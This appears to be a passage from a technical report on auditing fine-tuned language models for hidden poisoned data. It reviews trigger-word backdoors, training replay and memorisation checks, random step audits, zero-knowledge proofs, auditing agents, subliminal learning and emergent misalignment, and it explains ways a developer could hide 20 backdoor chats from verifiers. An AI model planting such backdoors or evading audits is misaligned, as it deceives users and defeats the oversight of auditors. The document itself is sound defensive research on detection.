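| 10% or more | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These shares are much smaller than those WARP could estimate reliably. The datasets had only 100 examples, though, so 1% means a single harmful example, which the model saw about 16 times during training. In a test with 10,000 varied examples, the rank correlation was still 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen. The trace therefore remains detectable in a dataset the size of the example adapter's, but 20 harmful examples would be only 0.2% of that dataset, a fifth of the smallest share in the table.

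The method does not carry over to backdoors. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers only when the prompt contained the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". TRACE's AUROC on these was 0.232, meaning it usually scored clean models as more harmful than backdoored ones. Adding 24 reference fine-tunes with the same backdoor for each model raised the AUROC to 0.721, with results ranging from 0.563 on OLMo to 0.990 on Qwen. With only eight such references, it was about 0.35. An auditor would therefore need many reference models with the backdoor they were looking for, and the detector would still often be wrong.

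## Can auditors check a declared dataset instead, and would that be enough?

If the developer hands over the dataset, the auditor can train the base model on it and compare the result with the weights received, instead of trying to recover the data from the weights. Adam, a low rank and 1,875 steps make that recovery very hard, but they don't make the training harder to repeat. To repeat it, the auditor also needs the batch order, the training settings and the random seed.

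Repeating the whole training run takes as much compute as the original. A single modern GPU could probably train the example adapter in about an hour, but for longer runs, auditors would want to repeat only a part.

### Repeating parts of the training

Even an honest repeat of the training doesn't give exactly the same weights, because GPUs add numbers in varying orders and so round them differently. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier twice for 200 epochs, with the same starting weights and batches. After one step, the two sets of weights were 0.1% as far apart as those of two independently trained networks. By the end, they were 95.5% as far apart. Forcing the GPU to calculate in a fixed order only reduced the final figure to 57%, and it made the classifier less accurate.

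Their scheme therefore checks short pieces of the training run. The developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch, and a hash of those examples (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change). For each epoch, the verifier repeats the training between checkpoints where the weights changed most, and accepts small differences from the saved weights. One checkpoint per epoch was enough in their tests, and many developers already save that often.

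Adapter checkpoints take little storage. The example adapter's matrices and Adam's two running averages together take up about 100 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Saving them every 25 steps would divide the training into 75 intervals and need less than 8 gigabytes.

Jia and colleagues designed their scheme to settle ownership disputes by catching people who claim to have trained a model they stole. It is less suited to finding undeclared data, because a few extra examples might not make an interval's weight update large enough to be among those the verifier checks, and their effect could be smaller than the differences the verifier accepts.

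### Testing what the model has just memorised

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, deal with false claims about the dataset. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier can repeat a few segments of the training, as before, but also has a cheaper test to run on every segment. It relies on the fact that language models briefly overfit to whatever they have just seen. For an example x and a checkpoint W,

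memorisation(x, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on x

This value should jump at the first checkpoint after the segment that contained x. Testing 1% of the examples in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

The scheme also fixes the order of the data. The developer has to compute the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one character reshuffles all of the data. This makes it very hard to train on one dataset and later find a harmless one that fits the same checkpoints.

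Choi and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They caught records that switched to a different training run halfway through, and records with made-up intermediate checkpoints. They could also tell when the developer had skipped some of the declared data, even when the skipped data was only 5% of a segment.

Undeclared additions are harder to catch, because the verifier can't measure how well the model has memorised text they don't have. In the test, the additions made the weights move unusually far, and repeating the suspicious segment confirmed that something was wrong. But the smallest addition tested was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, which is 12 times the size of the example adapter's whole dataset. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions that could still plant a backdoor. A developer can also hide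 the extra movement by skipping some declared examples to make room for the undeclared ones.

### Checking steps at random

Two schemes from 2026 choose what to check at random. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a customer pays an outside company to fine-tune a model, possibly with LoRA, on the customer's own data. The company saves the trained weights and the optimiser's state at the start and end of each training interval and publishes a hash of them. A random draw made after publication decides which intervals a committee will repeat. The committee computes the gradient of the same batch at its own final weights for the interval and at the company's, and compares the two gradients entry by entry. The permitted difference is based on honest runs on ten types of GPU.

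None of the attacks Su and colleagues tried passed this check, including skipped batches, lower precision and an attack designed around the check itself. In tests with unchanged training settings, the committee wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals. On a Qwen model, the scheme added 14.3% to total computation with 2,000-step intervals. The example adapter's entire training would fit into one such interval, so the committee would have to repeat all of it. Su and colleagues aim to catch only deviations that visibly change the gradient. It is unclear whether 20 extra examples would do so over 1,875 steps.

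*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that runs alongside the training, stores a fingerprint of each batch and of the weights before and after it, then repeats a random 1% of the updates. With these checks, training a model with 2 billion weights took up to 19% longer. Unlike the memorisation test, the method reliably detected additions, and it caught poisoning attacks of realistic size almost every time. But it assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the recording software, which runs in disguised form on the developer's own machines.

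Those tests used pretraining runs, where even a small share of poisoned data can affect many steps. A short fine-tune gives random checks fewer chances to catch undeclared data. If each step has a probability p of being checked and k steps contain undeclared examples, the chance of checking at least one of those steps is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the developer of the example adapter declares 9,980 chats and hides the 20 that plant the backdoor. The hidden chats affect at most 60 steps, or only six if the developer packs them together.

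| Steps with hidden examples | 1% of steps checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 74% |

An auditor should therefore check a much larger share of a short fine-tune than of a long training run, and might as well check the whole fine-tune.

Storage doesn't have to be a problem for longer runs either. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a system where the developer publishes one hash for each epoch's checkpoints and then keeps only the segments drawn for checking.

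### Proofs that keep the data secret

All these checks require someone to see the data, which a bank might not allow if the data contains real customer chats. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers in it.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also known as VeriLoRA, provides such a proof for LoRA training. The developer first publishes commitments, which keep the data secret but prevent the developer from changing it afterwards. The proof covers the whole training step, from the model's predictions to the new values of A and B. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing, so even one undeclared example in a proven step would be caught.

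However, these proofs take a very long time to produce and check. Liao and colleagues measured one training step on a single example. For Llama 2-7B, the commitments took 232 seconds and the verifier's check took 2.23 seconds. Generating the proof itself took another two to four minutes, depending on the model. The example adapter processes 30,000 examples over its three epochs. If the times grow in proportion to the number of examples, the commitments alone would take 81 days on one GPU. The verifier would need about 19 hours, much longer than repeating the training would take. Combining many proofs into one could reduce these times, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that proofs for ordinary adapters are already feasible.

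Secrecy also limits what an auditor learns. The proof shows that the adapter came from the data in the envelope, but the envelope could contain the 20 poisoned chats. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that partly solves this. After the developer has committed to the data, auditors can ask for the result of any calculation on them, such as how many examples contain a certain phrase, but they have to know which phrase to ask about.

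### What an agent finds when it has the data

Proving that a dataset is genuine doesn't show that it is safe. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested how well a language model can judge a fine-tune when it has the real dataset and the models from before and after fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has the same access.

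The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual examples, ask for a summary of the whole dataset, question both models and run code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and adapt them to the suspected attack, for instance by adding a trigger or translating them into a cipher. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues audited eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, 20 times each. The harmful datasets were hard to recognise because no single example was openly harmful.

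The table shows the share of audits of harmful fine-tunes that raised the alarm, at three rates of false alarms.

| What the agent could do | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Read the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
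| Use all the tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The paper's headline result is the 56.2% detection rate in the last row, which allows false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless fine-tunes. This figure is fragile because there were only 100 such audits, so 1% is a single false alarm. Allowing none lowers the detection rate to 6.2%. The results for the adapted benchmark are steadier. Having a second agent review ten audits and investigate further also made the results steadier. When only the data and the two models were available, this raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

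Having the data helped most with hidden triggers, which weight-based methods mostly failed to recover. The agent read the trigger in the training examples, tried it on both models and saw the fine-tuned one misbehave. It also learned a cipher from a few examples and used it to ask for instructions the original model would have refused to give. When only 1% of a dataset was harmful, the agent needed the summary of the whole dataset to find the harmful examples. In the example adapter's dataset, the harmful share is only 0.2%.

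Some false alarms were partly justified. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, although nobody had intended this. A basic audit cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tune.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

The agent's detection rate was lowest for an attack that used only number sequences as training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such sequences can pass a preference for cats from one model, the teacher, to another, the student, an effect called subliminal learning. Egler and colleagues reproduced the effect with a misaligned teacher, one that behaves harmfully in many situations. They trained GPT-4.1 on the teacher's numbers and confirmed that the resulting model gave harmful answers.

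A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Its output is the first weight times the first entry of the input, plus the second weight times the second entry. The base model has weights (0, 0), and its developer changes them to (0, 2) to make the teacher. For the input (0, 1), which stands for a question about the trait, the output rises from 0 to 2. For the input (1, 1), which stands for a number puzzle, the teacher's output is also 2.

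A student starts from the same base model and learns to answer 2 to the puzzle. Gradient descent moves both its weights equally, to (1, 1). Its output for the trait question is now 1, half the teacher's, although it was not trained on that question. Someone reading the training data would see only the puzzle and its answer.

In a different base model, the puzzle and the trait question might not share any weights, in which case the trait would not transfer. Egler and colleagues consider this an unlikely attack on a fine-tuning service, since the attacker may need a misaligned teacher with the same architecture. But no check on the dataset would catch it, because the developer could declare all the data truthfully and an exact repeat of the training would confirm the declaration.

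When the agent did flag the number model, its reason was often poor. It suspected that the repeated instruction to give "just the numbers" was a trick for getting around the model's safeguards. It then used that instruction in its own tests, which happened to bring out harmful answers.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Someone reading a dataset that causes emergent misalignment can see what is wrong with the data but is unlikely to predict the result. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it also began to give malicious advice and deceive users on unrelated topics. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes did not. The same kind of code can therefore be harmful or fairly harmless to train on, depending on the request that comes with it.

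In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients reveal the connection. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from a Qwen and a Mistral model that had become misaligned in this way. They then computed the gradients of these answers and of 12,000 code examples, half of them insecure, using only the last four blocks of each model. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and those of the harmful answers.

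The scores separated insecure from secure examples with an AUROC of 0.865 for Mistral but only 0.604 for Qwen. Before the insecure-code training, the figures were 0.431 and 0.552, so the fine-tuning made little difference for Qwen. The Qwen model also failed badly when the harmful answers came from Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.247.

These numbers are too low for an auditor to pick out a few bad examples. Suppose that 20 of the example adapter's 10,000 examples were bad and that the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width. An auditor who read the 1,000 examples with the highest scores would find about 12 of the 20 at Mistral's AUROC and about four at Qwen's, compared with about two if the 1,000 were chosen at random.

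The gradients might also differ partly because the misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. A test on insecure code that the models had not trained on would help to settle this. The auditor must already have examples of the harmful behaviour to make the comparison.

The method did better at filtering a large dataset. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against a collection of unsafe answers and removed the highest-scoring 20%. On a small Qwen model, this cut the success rate of an automated attack on its safeguards from 47.7% to 37%. When a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the text, the rate only fell to 47.3%. The removed examples included simple arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run Python code, which few auditors would consider dangerous.

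### When to ask for the text and when to test the behaviour

Auditors sometimes need to know which texts a model was trained on. A regulator may want to know whether a bank used real customers' records, or a publisher may want to know whether a developer used its books. The model's behaviour can't settle this, because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it. The auditor therefore needs the dataset and some proof that it is complete. A developer also needs the text to remove bad examples and train again.

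Someone deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know what it will do, and the declared dataset can guide the testing. If the 20 poisoned chats are in the declared data, an auditor can notice the odd phrase they share and try it on both models, which is far easier than guessing the phrase. But finding nothing suspicious in the data is weak evidence of safety, since harmless-looking data such as number sequences and arithmetic stories can also change how a model behaves. The auditor would still have to test the model widely, including on subjects the training data never mention.
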